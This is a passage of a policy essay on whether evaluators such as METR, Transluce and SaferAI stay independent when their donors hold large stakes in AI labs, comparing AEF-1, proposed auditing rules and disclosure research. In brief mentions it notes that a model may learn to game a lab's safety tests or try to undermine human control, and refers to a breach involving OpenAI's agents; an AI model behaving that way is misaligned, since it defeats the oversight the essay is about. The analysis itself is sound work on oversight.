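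The same essay gives a better example of the pressure on grantees. Coefficient declined a request for $1 million from the founder of Coordinal Research, an AI safety platform. He later described the field as having "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them". He had reason to be disappointed, his organisation was not an evaluator, and nothing in the essay connects the refusal to Anthropic's shares. But an organisation that depends on one big funder has an obvious reason to guess what that funder wants to hear.

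Funding could also shape the field without changing anyone's work. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* summarises a March 2026 essay which argued that organisations whose conclusions suit the AI companies get funded, while those whose conclusions might restrict the industry struggle. Even if nobody planned this, evaluators with unwelcome views would stay small or close. The survivors' published reports would not reveal the problem, so a researcher would have to study the organisations that failed to get money. Tallinn does not fit this theory well, because a donor who wants a cap on computing power is unlikely to deny money to groups that favour limits on the industry.

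Transluce is the best-documented example of an evaluator supported by Anthropic wealth, although critics usually focus on METR. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that 32 percent of its 2025 revenue came from unrestricted donations from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees, and 6 percent from those of OpenAI employees. Transluce received nothing from the labs themselves and refuses any funding that would give a funder editorial control, but its Anthropic donors still depend on the company for their pay. The figures do not show how many employees gave, or how much of the money came from shares.

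If these donations influenced Transluce's work for OpenAI, they would be more likely to make the findings too harsh than too lenient. The forum commenter had worried about this.

Evaluators may also adjust their work for donors who have not given yet. An evaluator planning several years ahead might be careful around lab staff who are about to become rich. METR limits this risk by refusing lab employees' donations, but the rule as worded on its website would not obviously stop a former employee who had kept their shares from donating.

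### Friendships and shared offices

SE Gyges published *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* within days of Dario Amodei's proposal to embed evaluators, and answered "No" in the subtitle. Gyges argues that METR is not meaningfully independent, that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. In Gyges's view, METR is so inadequate a check that offering it as one looks like an attempt to evade oversight.

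In a passage that Gyges quotes, METR discloses that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies". It adds that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges appreciates the candour but thinks the disclosure understates the problem. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally count as conflicted, and Gyges thinks a similar standard would probably require METR to withdraw from assessing Anthropic.

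The comparison shows how much stricter the rules for auditors are. But METR does not say in its disclosure how many staff have such ties or how close those ties are, so Gyges's conclusion about the whole organisation is a guess. METR could also keep a conflicted person off a particular assessment without withdrawing altogether. Its stated policy is to reduce conflicts where possible and disclose the rest in its reports.

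Constellation, a workspace in Berkeley, hosts more than 200 people a week from dozens of AI safety organisations in nonprofits, universities, industry and government, according to its description on the job-board page *All Employers*. Dozens of people from its programmes have gone on to safety jobs at organisations including METR, Redwood Research, Anthropic and OpenAI. Constellation presents this network as a strength, and it probably does help people share research, but it also means that people who test models may have trained alongside the people who build them.

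METR's staff may be less uniform than this suggests. In another online discussion, someone involved in METR's hiring wrote that only about two or three of its employees at the time had worked full-time on technical AI safety before joining. A sceptic replied that they recognised about half the names on the staff list from four to eight years around the field. Both could be right, since people can spend years in a community before getting a full-time job in it.

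Personal ties have also become a political issue. Curi (2026) reports in the Axios article *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have singled out evaluators, including people at METR, for their links to effective altruism and to the companies they would police. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach, which involved OpenAI's agents, is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and official who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee also left to work at METR.

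A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. That rules out the most serious conflict, in which the investigator's spouse was already on the board, but leaves open whether Christiano and OpenAI had begun discussing the position before it ended. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from the labs are well suited to evaluating models. This is a good reason to hire them, but they might still go easy on former colleagues.

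Different donors would not solve most of these problems. The marriage and the shared office have nothing to do with who owns Anthropic stock. Even if governments paid for all of METR's work, Anthropic could still end METR's access. METR's staff would also still be small for the task. Its website names 27 technical employees besides its leadership, and two of the largest labs now want its help.

METR itself has warned against treating its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude, which were informal pilots, as audits. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes an earlier statement in which METR wrote that it had not intended to claim to provide "meaningful oversight or accountability". METR's access has grown greatly since then, so the statement is a poor guide to what it does now. But METR and Gyges once agreed that the public should not rely on those early tests as a check on the labs.

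### Who has to prove what

Someone who calls an evaluator biased normally has to show it, but the forum commenter argued that a known financial tie shifts the burden of proof to the evaluator. A reasonable policymaker can then discount what the evaluator says until it shows that its work is free of the tie's influence. The commenter thought this would be hard to show in such a technical and fast-moving field, and that rivals such as OpenAI would have a reason to keep bringing up the tie. A firewall between the funders with Anthropic ties and the people who choose grants might help somewhat.

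Later events suggest that the burden is hard to meet. According to METR, much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's first embedded assessment had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were significantly uncertain about it. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement about material that experts might reasonably interpret differently.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks much of the talk about outside groups "verifying" and "auditing" safety claims is premature (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*, 2026). There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and a model that does well on a lab's tests may only have learned to game them. Evaluators therefore have to rely on judgement, and they cannot answer doubts about their independence by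 pointing to a standard procedure. This gives outsiders more reason to care about who an evaluator's friends and funders are.

Joe Bak-Coleman makes a similar argument in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, using an analogy to the oil industry. Bak-Coleman asks readers to imagine that the companies are BP and Shell, the charities have names like "Carboniferous Giving", and the evaluators are called "Cleaner Futures". Would anyone think that putting a charity between the oil companies and the evaluators had removed the companies' influence? Bak-Coleman expects defenders to reply that some billionaires have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles, or that former lab employees have sold their shares. The objection is to the structure, so these replies would not answer it.

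The comparison with oil investors is persuasive that these donors appear to have a conflict of interest. But it leaves out an important part of the defenders' case, which is that the donors invested because they fear AI could wipe out humanity. Few oil investors have a similar motive. Still, outsiders cannot verify a donor's motives, and might not be reassured by them anyway.

The critics have the most direct evidence for their claim that these donors damage evaluators' credibility. Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives see existing safety and benchmarking groups as too closely tied to the top AI companies. It is unclear how much of this distrust comes from donors' shares and how much from friendships or a dislike of effective altruism, so new donors might not win these people over.

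Some of the suggested alternatives have larger conflicts of interest. Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor, evaluates AI systems for paying clients. Elon Musk, whose company builds the Grok models, suggested that American and Chinese labs could review each other's work.

The burden-of-proof argument also needs a limit. If any tie disqualified an evaluator, there might be nobody left to do the work. One participant in an older discussion of METR denied that it was truly independent, but could not think of an organisation better placed to test Anthropic's models. It would be more useful to require more proof from evaluators with stronger ties. SaferAI, whose reported main funder was an early Anthropic investor, would then have to prove more than METR, which has many donors.

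### What the evaluators' rules leave out

People involved in the AI Evaluator Forum answered Bak-Coleman by pointing to AEF-1, the association's standard for independent evaluations. AEF-1 bars the lab from having organisational or financial control over the evaluator and requires the evaluator to disclose potential conflicts. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) replied that the standard has large gaps and ignores the established research on conflicts of interest.

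AEF-1's employment question, for example, asks whether anyone working on an evaluation also works for the lab or a direct competitor. That leaves out people who have just left a lab or have a job offer from one. By contrast, the scientific journal *PNAS* treats competing interests as relevant if they occurred in the 48 months before an author submitted a paper.

Bak-Coleman found ties between evaluators and AI labs that the AEF-1 checklist did not capture. One of the people behind METR's assessment of Anthropic was talking to Anthropic about a job, but METR could still answer "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then contributed to METR's evaluation of OpenAI, and the report's AEF-1 checklist did not mention his earlier job. However, Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks is the disclosure section of METR's own report, so METR did disclose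 that conflict even though AEF-1 had no question covering it.

Investments by labs raise a further problem. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI has since named Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors. If Anthropic still has the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not stop Goodfire from doing the work. Bak-Coleman notes that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Even so, this link is more direct than most of those involving donors, because the investor is a lab.

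Bak-Coleman also objects that an evaluator can meet the standard while its donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. In the post's invented example, a father invests in an AI company that his children founded. One of them leaves to start an evaluator, which the father's charity funds, and the evaluator then assesses the company. According to Bak-Coleman, no specific question on the AEF-1 checklist would reveal this. Tallinn's reported funding of SaferAI follows much the same route, but without the family connection.

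Transluce designed its policy to meet AEF-1 and discloses more about its funding than most critics could have found out on their own. But the percentages it has promised to publish cover only money from AI developers and their employees, so they could leave out a large gift from an outside investor such as Moskovitz or Tallinn.

### Critics expect errors in opposite directions

In a thread on X, Kevin Bass makes two accusations that are hard to combine. Bass argues that METR "cannot afford to disrupt that growth" in the value of Anthropic's shares, so we should expect it to be lenient. But Bass also argues that the same money pays for an "AI Doom Machine", in which frightening claims about AI create publicity for Anthropic's models, attract money to safety organisations, and build support for regulation that Anthropic could use to its advantage. If so, we should expect METR to exaggerate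 the danger.

This argument relies partly on an unsupported link between METR and Good Ventures, and on Bass's doubtful prediction that many of METR's funders would fail along with Anthropic. The UK government and the Pew and Packard charities existed for decades before Anthropic. Even Good Ventures would probably survive, since it held billions of dollars in assets before the reported transfer of Anthropic shares. Bass's claim that people move between these organisations and belong to the same community is better supported.

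The political attacks that Curi describes have the same tension. Critics complain that evaluators have ties to effective altruism, a movement known for worrying about AI, and also to AI companies. The first complaint suggests that evaluators will be too alarmed, and the second that they will be too forgiving.

A critic who treats both mild and harsh reports as proof of bias cannot learn anything from either. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50 percent chance that an evaluator is biased in Anthropic's favour, and expects a mild report 80 percent of the time from a biased evaluator and 50 percent of the time from an unbiased one. A mild report should then raise the reader's estimate of the chance of bias to about 62 percent, and a harsh one should lower it to about 29 percent. Whatever the numbers, if a mild report raises suspicion, a harsh one must reduce it. If biased and unbiased evaluators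 are equally likely to publish a mild report, the reader cannot learn anything about bias from the result.

Critics can avoid this problem by saying in advance which errors they expect. The forum commenter predicted leniency towards Anthropic and harshness towards OpenAI, which researchers could check by comparing how an evaluator treats similar failings at the two labs. Bass's two accusations could be combined into the testable claim that evaluators exaggerate the power of AI models, which excites investors and alarms the public, but play down faults in Anthropic's safeguards. A report that exposed such faults would then count against the theory. Bak-Coleman predicts no particular error because the argument is mainly about trust. Researchers could test that argument by surveying informed outsiders, but it gives no reason to think that any given finding is wrong.

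Even a clear prediction can be hard to apply to a real report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models the company had in mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A reader could cite the first finding as evidence of leniency or the second as evidence of alarmism. It is also unclear whether the second finding would help or hurt shareholders. It suggests that Anthropic's models were more capable than the company had acknowledged, which might impress investors, but also that Anthropic may have missed its own warning sign. METR published the review two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, when either impression could have affected the price.

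## The case for judging the arrangement rather than the donor

A third position in the dispute is that outsiders should judge the arrangement between donor and evaluator instead of guessing at donors' motives. A reader who can't tell whether METR's review of Anthropic's risk report was too mild or too alarmed is even less able to tell what METR's donors hoped it would find. But outsiders can check, at least in principle, who pays the evaluator and how much, who controls what it publishes, and what it must disclose. The answers also stay the same if a donor proves less high-minded than expected, or dies and leaves the shares to someone else.

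Universities already handle research money this way. Under MIT's *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Research Policy*, researchers disclose certain financial interests and the university decides how to handle any conflicts. A conflict does not imply that anyone has done wrong. Some conflicts must be eliminated, but often the researcher can keep the investment and do the research under conditions that limit the risk of bias.

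*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury et al., 2026) applies the same idea to AI. It argues that designers of oversight bodies should expect bias and manage it, because expertise and good intentions do not prevent it. Forensic science had to develop safeguards for this reason. Evaluators may hold views about AI under this approach, as long as those views do not settle the finding in advance. This is a fairer test for people in effective altruism than requiring testers to have no opinions, since such testers would be hard to find and probably not very good at the job.

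If we judge the arrangement rather than the donor, Jaan Tallinn would not have to prove that he invested in Anthropic out of fear, and his critics could object without calling him insincere. A randomised experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat also found that changing who picks and pays auditors can change what they report. But this approach depends on rules that cover the donor's stake in the lab, and most existing rules are about the labs' own money.

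### Whom the existing rules bind

The law is still vague about independence. From 2028 Illinois will require large AI developers to have a yearly third-party audit, and Kalkar and colleagues report that the auditor must be "financially independent" of frontier companies. Yet *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes text that requires the developer itself to "retain" the auditor, so the requirement can't rule out all payments between them. It seems to be about how much an auditor depends on labs, and applying it to a donor's investments would be a stretch. A bill proposed in Ohio is broader. It would license evaluators that show independence from the AI industry and let the state revoke the licence if that independence were compromised. A regulator might apply that to an evaluator whose main donor was a large shareholder in a lab.

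In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose stricter rules modelled on older kinds of auditing. Lead auditors could not hold a direct stake in the company they audit, but the rules would be more lenient about indirect holdings, such as shares inside a broad fund. They also cite a benchmark from other fields that treats auditors as too dependent on a client if it provides more than 10 to 15 percent of their revenue. British accounting rules, for example, use 10 percent for listed clients and 15 percent for others. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships, and people moving between labs and auditors would have to wait out a cooling-off period.

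These proposals would bind auditors, their staff and the companies that pay them. The paper's many authors include people from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce, SaferAI and Epoch AI, so evaluators helped write the standard that others may use to judge them. But the paper recommends an "auditor of auditors" with power to revoke accreditation, rather than leaving evaluators to police themselves. This body would be similar to the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies.

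AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, binds an evaluator and a lab for one evaluation, and only if the evaluator adopts it. As Bak-Coleman observed, an evaluator could answer all of AEF-1's specific questions without mentioning a donor's shares. But AEF-1 also has a general requirement, which Bak-Coleman quotes, that the evaluator disclose "potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation". A donor who supplies much of the evaluator's budget and owns much of the lab surely creates such a conflict. However, the evaluator decides what is relevant, which weakens the requirement.

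AEF-1 is also lenient about ties to competitors, as Anthropic's investment in Goodfire showed. Bak-Coleman contrasts it with a stricter rule that American heart specialists use when they write treatment guidelines. Under that rule, a tie to a company counts as a conflict of interest if the company makes a competing product, and a panel member with such a tie may discuss the affected recommendations but not vote on them. A similar rule for AI would cover donors with Anthropic shares who fund tests of OpenAI's models.

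On 18 September 2026 more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter to labs. Under its conditions, labs should not own or govern the evaluators they embed, or have other significant business with them. Evaluators should not take payment that depends on their findings, and they should "disclose and mitigate" potential conflicts. The signatories include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and senior staff of several evaluators, all signing personally, so the letter does not commit their organisations. None of its five conditions mentions donors' holdings.

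Anthropic's criteria apply to the evaluators it chooses, and Anthropic decides who meets them. The criterion against financial dependence is easier for a large firm to meet than a small one. Accenture could receive far more from Anthropic than METR's whole budget without depending on the money, though the team doing the evaluations might depend on it. The ban on equity prevents an evaluator from owning part of the lab, but it does not prevent a large shareholder in the lab from owning part of the evaluator. Google and Amazon, two of Anthropic's biggest investors, both bought into Hugging Face in 2023, and Anthropic is in early discussions with Hugging Face about evaluation work.

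Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) takes the opposite approach to METR, which refuses the labs' money. Apollo generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market price, and refuses any other grants or investments from them. It argues that evaluators deserve fair pay and that the field should model itself on established industries, at least until better ways of paying exist. This makes some sense, since a fee avoids the feeling of obligation that a gift can leave, but a client can still decide not to hire Apollo again. Apollo will not accept pay that depends on the result, and it keeps anyone with a financial interest in a lab off evaluations of that lab. These norms apply to Apollo, its staff and its clients, but do not mention its donors.

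Coefficient Giving's policy is the only one of these written for a grantmaker, and it is strict about even small conflicts of interest. Staff must disclose any gift worth more than $50 that they cannot politely refuse. Grant investigators update their list of friends, relatives, past employers and financial supporters at least once a year. It would be odd if a grant investigator had to declare such a gift while nobody had to declare several billion dollars of Anthropic stock behind the grants. Coefficient Giving may have unpublished rules for its funders.

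### Why METR stopped taking lab employees' money

In a fundraising exchange the year after it won its Audacious Project grant, METR said it was open to gifts from individual lab employees, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and employees' gifts made up less than half of its funding. That limit would have allowed lab employees as a group to become METR's largest source of money. According to its *Why donate?*, METR now refuses any donation made by a lab employee or at an employee's direction.

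The words "at the direction of" matter because many employees will give through donor-advised funds. The fund is legally the donor, but the employee recommends the grant, so the ban should apply. It would not obviously apply to an employee who gives to a pooled fund and lets the managers choose. METR also recommends donating through a website that passes the money on in batches, so the ban probably depends partly on donors reading and obeying the notice.

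An older discussion raised a similar problem with Google, which matches its employees' gifts to charity. One participant wondered whether METR should reject the matching money, given that it was trying to stay independent of the labs. Another thought refusing money on principle was a mistake, and believed a match would give Google no legal hold over METR. Under the present ban, METR would refuse the employee's gift, so Google would have nothing to match.

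If METR cared only about control, it could have kept taking money from junior engineers, who have no say over its access to their employer's models. Refusing their money makes sense only if the financial tie itself is a problem, or looks like one. The same reasoning applies to an outside investor who donates. Unless Tallinn has sold most of his Anthropic shares, he has a larger financial stake in the company than most of its engineers do.

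Some differences favour the investor over the employee. A lab's managers could in theory encourage staff to support a friendly evaluator, and an employee may have worked on the system that METR is testing. An outside investor usually has no boss at the lab and no work to defend. It is also much easier to check where someone works than what they own, so if METR refused every donor with any stake in a lab, it would have to ask about pension funds.

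These are good reasons to treat a small shareholder differently from an employee, but they are weaker for someone who is reportedly an observer on Anthropic's board. An observer has no vote, but may hear the company's plans and get to know the people who run it. METR could adopt a narrower rule and refuse, or at least limit, gifts from anyone who has a formal role at a lab or keeps a large part of their wealth in one. It would then have to ask major donors about their ties to labs, which some might dislike.

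### One evaluator under every rule

Suppose an evaluator has a yearly budget of $10 million and gets $3 million of it from one donor. The donor has $5 billion, of which $4.5 billion is in Anthropic shares, but has never worked for the company. The evaluator works inside Anthropic, but it takes no money from labs and its staff own no shares in them.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Result for this evaluator |
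|---|---|---|
| Illinois law, from 2028 | Auditors of large developers | Probably passes, because the donor is not a developer |
| Brundage and colleagues | Auditors, their lead staff and paying clients | No banned stake; 30 percent is at least twice the benchmark, but the donor is not a client |
| AEF-1 | Evaluator and lab, for one evaluation | Passes the specific questions; the general duty to disclose arguably applies |
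| AI Evaluator Forum letter | Nobody formally; addressed to labs | Breaks none of the bans; "disclose and mitigate" arguably applies |
| Anthropic's criteria | Evaluators that Anthropic chooses | Passes on equity and on dependence on the lab |
| Apollo Research's norms | Apollo, its staff and its clients | Passes |
| METR's donation ban | Lab employees who want to give | Passes, unless the donor takes a job at a lab |
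| METR's conflict test | METR's assessments | Probably has to mitigate or disclose |
| Coefficient Giving's policy | Coefficient's own staff | The donor's shares fall outside the public summary |

None of the specific bans would stop this donor from giving. METR would have to refuse $50 from a receptionist at Anthropic but could accept $3 million from this person. The critics are right that this is a gap, but they overstate it. METR's conflict test, which depends on what a reasonable outsider would think, is broad enough to cover a donor's shares. So are the general duties in AEF-1 and the letter. But under all of these rules the evaluator judges its own conflict, and it may not know what the donor owns.

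A grant from a donor who holds lab shares looks better when judged by who controls the evaluator's resources. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) studied twelve African evaluation projects and the joint tests run by national AI safety institutes. They count a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control if the funder cannot withdraw it at will during the funded period, but free credits from a technology provider as only partly so. By this measure, METR's free use of the labs' models is a bigger weakness than a grant from a lab shareholder. But Adan and colleagues also think an independent evaluator must be able to keep working over time, and a grant gives it no control over what happens when the money runs out.

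Whether the donor renews the grant matters far more to the evaluator than whether the donor's shares lose value. Suppose the evaluator publishes a damning report and Anthropic's shares fall 5 percent. The donor loses $225 million, or 4.5 percent of their fortune. If they cut all their giving in proportion, the evaluator loses $135,000, which is less than 1.4 percent of its budget and easily survivable. It would be in serious trouble only if the donor chose not to renew the grant, which would cost it the whole $3 million. A good remedy should therefore make it harder for the donor to punish an unwelcome report and give the evaluator less reason to fear punishment.

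### Disclosure can make advice worse

Almost all these rules rely on disclosure, which takes little effort and is hard to object to. But disclosure can backfire. *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, a 2005 paper by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, describes an experiment in which some participants guessed the value of the coins in several jars, which they saw only briefly and from a distance. Other participants got a closer look and advised them. Advisers who earned more when the guesses were accurate suggested about $16 on average. Advisers who earned more when the guesses were high suggested about $20 if the guessers weren't told about this incentive, and about $24 if they were.

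The guessers who knew about the conflict did discount the advice, but not by enough. Their average guess was about $18, compared with about $17 among those who did not know. They also made larger errors and earned less money, so the warning hurt the people it was meant to protect. Advisers may have exaggerated because they expected guessers to discount what they said. They may also have felt that it was more acceptable to mislead guessers who had been warned.

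The same researchers found support for both explanations in a 2011 paper, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*. They also found that people discounted biased advice better when they could compare it directly with unbiased advice. This supports the open letter's request that labs embed several evaluators and let them publish their disagreements. Having several evaluators would help most if they had different kinds of funders, since two reports paid for by Anthropic shareholders would not give readers an unbiased report for comparison.

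Later work suggests that disclosure works better when advisers can avoid the conflict. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sunita Sah and Loewenstein found that advisers who could avoid a conflict were more likely to do so if they would otherwise have to disclose it. Bryan Church and Xi Kuang reported in 2009 that disclosure also reduced bias when the people receiving advice could punish dishonest advisers. Evaluators can turn donors away, as METR has done, so a duty to disclose might influence whose money they accept. Punishment is harder to arrange while no outside body can discipline an evaluator.

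The coin experiment is also a loose comparison because the advisers were strangers with no reputation to protect, and they knew that a higher guess would pay them more. METR publishes under its own name and hopes people will trust its next report. But when a lab redacts much of the evidence, readers, like the guessers, have to rely on someone with a closer view. METR secured the right to disclose when Anthropic had redacted something and whether any finding depended heavily on it. This is more useful than a general warning because it shows readers where they need to rely on METR's judgement.

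An evaluator could publish the share of its budget that each major donor provides, and roughly how much of that donor's wealth is in each lab. A statement like "some of our supporters have investments in AI companies" would tell readers very little, because it would be true of almost any charity. The evaluator would have to ask donors about their holdings, though, and those who value their privacy might prefer to fund something else.

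### Separating the donor from the decision

A firewall would let a donor pay for evaluation without choosing the evaluators. The donor would give to a grantmaker, whose staff would decide on each grant and keep those decisions confidential until they were final. This would stop the donor from interfering with a particular grant. But the staff would still know where the money came from, and the donor could still reduce next year's total or move to a grantmaker they liked better. A donor-advised fund would not work as a firewall, because it leaves the choice of evaluators to the donor.

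A longer commitment would protect the evaluator better. If the imaginary donor paid five years' support in advance, the evaluator would have $15 million that it could not lose over any report. The pressure would return as the fifth year approached, and the donor could not withdraw the money if the evaluator's work became poor. The open letter asks for funding that evaluators can count on even after they reach unflattering conclusions. Its signatories had retaliation by labs in mind, but an evaluator needs the same protection from its donors. This would matter more if labs made embedded assessments continuous, as Charnock and colleagues advise, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. An evaluator on a one-year grant would publish about four of these reports before asking its donor for more money.

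A pooled fund puts many contributors' money under one administrator. Kalkar and colleagues propose such a fund to separate those who pay for evaluations from those who conduct them. Its administrator could choose a second evaluator to review a disputed finding and pay for the review from a protected reserve. No single contributor could then punish an evaluator by withdrawing. But the administrator would have a great deal of power, so evaluators' independence would depend on who appoints the administrator.

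Pooling donations does little for evaluators' independence if most contributors own shares in the same lab. A pool funded by newly rich Anthropic employees would have hundreds of contributors, but most of their wealth would come from Anthropic shares, and pooling could hide this. To support independence, a pool would have to publish how much of its money came from people with large stakes in each lab.

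A cap on each donor's share of the budget would limit how much any one donor could take away. Suppose the imaginary evaluator adopted a 15 percent cap and could not replace the lost money. With $7 million from other sources, it could take at most about $1.24 million from the donor, and its budget would fall to about $8.24 million. Under a 10 percent cap, it could take about $780,000 and would lose more than a fifth of its budget. A large evaluator might tolerate that loss, but a strict cap would make it almost impossible to start a new evaluator, since the first donor usually provides most of the money.

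A cap on each donor can also miss the problem when many donors hold shares in the same lab. If enough Anthropic employees gave to Transluce, each could have provided far less than 10 percent of its revenue while together they provided about the same share as the imaginary donor. A better rule would cap the total from everyone with a large stake in the same lab. An evaluator could phase the cap in over its first few years so that it does not have to turn away the donor who made it possible.

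Selling all the shares and putting the money into something unrelated to AI would remove the donor's financial interest. Some donors would resist because they expect the shares to rise and want to give away the gains. Others may not yet be free to sell after Anthropic's listing. A large sale shortly before a damaging report could also raise suspicions that the embedded evaluator had used its nonpublic knowledge of the company to warn its donor. The donor could avoid this by publishing a fixed schedule of sales in advance, but would still have a stake in Anthropic until the last sale.

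## Whether promising to give the money away removes the motive to protect it

A donor who sells every share in Anthropic no longer gains or loses money when evaluators criticise the company. The effect is less clear when a donor keeps the shares but promises the proceeds to charity. Defenders stress that a higher share price won't make such a donor richer, while critics argue that people can want money for their causes as badly as for themselves.

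### What a harsh finding costs the donor

The following model is only an illustration, and nobody has measured these quantities for a real donor. A donor holds shares worth W and has pledged a fraction p of them to charity. The donor values each dollar kept at u and each dollar given away at b. An evaluator is about to publish a harsh finding, which the donor expects to cut the share price by a fraction d. The finding would then cost the donor:

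d × W × ((1 − p) × u + p × b)

The first part, d × W, is the fall in the value of the shares. The rest is how much the donor minds losing each dollar of that value, on average. The donor favours the harsh finding if they care more about averting the harm they expect it to avert than about this loss.

Suppose the stake is worth $7 billion, the donor has pledged all of it, and the price falls by 5 percent. The donor still has as much to spend on themselves, but their causes will get $350 million less. That is more than a third of what Coefficient Giving has committed to GiveWell for 2026. The table shows how much this drop would cost donors, depending on what fraction they pledge and how much they care about giving. It sets u at 1, so the costs are in dollars of the donor's own spending.

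| Fraction pledged | A given dollar is worth nothing to the donor | Half as much as a kept dollar | The same | Twice as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $350 million | $350 million | $350 million | $350 million |
| 80 percent | $70 million | $210 million | $350 million | $630 million |
| All | $0 | $175 million | $350 million | $700 million |

A pledge to give away all the money removes the donor's motive to protect it only if the donor places no value on what the donations would achieve. A donor who values giving the money as much as keeping it has the same motive as before, and one who values giving it more has a stronger motive.

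Donors who pledge freely probably belong towards the right of the table, because they chose to give away money they could have kept. An extra dollar also buys very little for someone who already has billions. Moskovitz and Tuna's reported transfer of their Anthropic shares to a nonprofit would remove the "kept" part of the cost, but that may have been the smaller part for a couple that rich.

For some donors, b really is small. Some may pledge because their friends did and then lose interest in the money. Others may care a great deal but have run out of good projects, so another $350 million would achieve little. That shortage could become common if the new fortunes from Anthropic and OpenAI all reach the same few causes at once. Donors who have lost interest don't help the defenders much, though, because the defenders' case relies on donors who care intensely about the world.

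A donor might also care about other people's pledges. The founders' promised gifts were worth about $79 billion before the listing, so a 5 percent fall would reduce their value by about $4 billion, over eleven times the loss to the hypothetical donor's own pledge. Even a donor who has sold all their own shares has a reason to regret the fall if they expect the founders to support similar causes. Drake Thomas made a similar point about working at Anthropic.

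### Whether the loss would be large enough to matter

Defenders can answer that most findings barely move a share price. Few investors would sell because an evaluator thought a lab's monitoring was a little weak. If the price fell by half a percent, the imaginary donor's causes would lose $35 million, a tenth of the earlier figure. Some alarming findings might raise the price, because a model that is dangerously good at hacking may also be very good at paid work.

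But the most important findings could also affect the share price most. If a report led a lab to shelve its best model, the shares might fall by 30 percent, and the donor's causes would lose $2.1 billion. A donor could have a strong motive to doubt that report, even if dozens of ordinary ones caused no concern.

Since Anthropic's listing in November 2026, anyone can watch its share price react to a report, but the price also moves a great deal for other reasons. The shares first traded publicly at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at $81.91 five days later, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026). A holding worth $7 billion at the first price would have lost almost $1.9 billion. Fortune reported that by 4 December the shares were about 45 percent above their $83 offer price. With swings this large, a donor would struggle to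 tell whether a report had caused a 5 percent fall, unless the fall came within minutes of publication.

The listing also affects the defenders' second answer, that a worried donor can sell. In May 2026, a donor who wanted to remove a conflict of interest by selling needed permission from the lab that evaluators were testing. Axios' *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales* (2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that any sale its board had not approved was void.

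Shareholders now have to wait for lock-ups to expire instead, on a timetable set out in MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Up to 315 million shares held by employees, consultants, and non-founder directors and officers became eligible for sale on the first day. Four more releases between 15 December and 2 February will free up to 1.3 billion shares. Even then, holders can sell only about a tenth of the 15.5 billion shares that the agreements cover. The rest become eligible in stages over the following year, so a large outside investor may not be able to sell its stake quickly.

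Novaknown reports that each founder sold about 3.4 million shares in the offering, for about $280 million. These sales made up only about 1.4 percent of the founders' combined holdings, so they hardly changed the founders' interest in the share price. As the lock-ups expire, donors will find it harder to say that they hold shares because they can't sell them. Some will have good reasons to wait, such as expecting a higher price and therefore more to give, but they will then be choosing to keep the conflict of interest.

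The defenders' third answer, that the harm averted may be much larger than the loss, is the strongest. Suppose the donor values avoiding an AI catastrophe at $1 trillion. The harsh finding is worth the $350 million loss if it reduces the chance of catastrophe by more than about 1 in 2,900. At $100 trillion, roughly what the world economy produces in a year, a reduction of 1 in 286,000 is enough. Someone who thinks AI could end humanity might set the value even higher.

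But the donor still has to judge the danger correctly. In the trillion-dollar example, the donor should welcome a finding that lowers the risk by 1 in 2,000 and regret one that lowers it by 1 in 4,000. Nobody can reliably tell these findings apart, so a small, sincere error would be enough to change whether the donor welcomes a finding.

A donor who believes that Anthropic is the most careful lab may also worry that a harsh finding would drive its customers to a less careful one. That belief could be right, and someone with no shares could hold it. But it is convenient for a shareholder, because it gives them an altruistic reason to protect the company.

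Donors decide whether to fund an evaluator, though they do not usually decide what it publishes. Suppose the imaginary donor considers a $3 million grant to an evaluator that has a 1 in 10 chance of publishing a report that cuts the share price by 5 percent. The expected loss to the donor's causes is $35 million, more than eleven times the grant. This loss counts against the grant only if the report would not appear without the funding. A donor might still gradually come to favour evaluators whose work is useful but commercially harmless, without ever objecting to a finding.

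### Lying when charity benefits

In the model, donors calculate their interests, but critics worry more about bias that donors do not notice. Researchers have run many experiments on whether people behave less honestly when someone else gains. Most measure deliberate lying, which is easier to detect in a laboratory than biased judgement.

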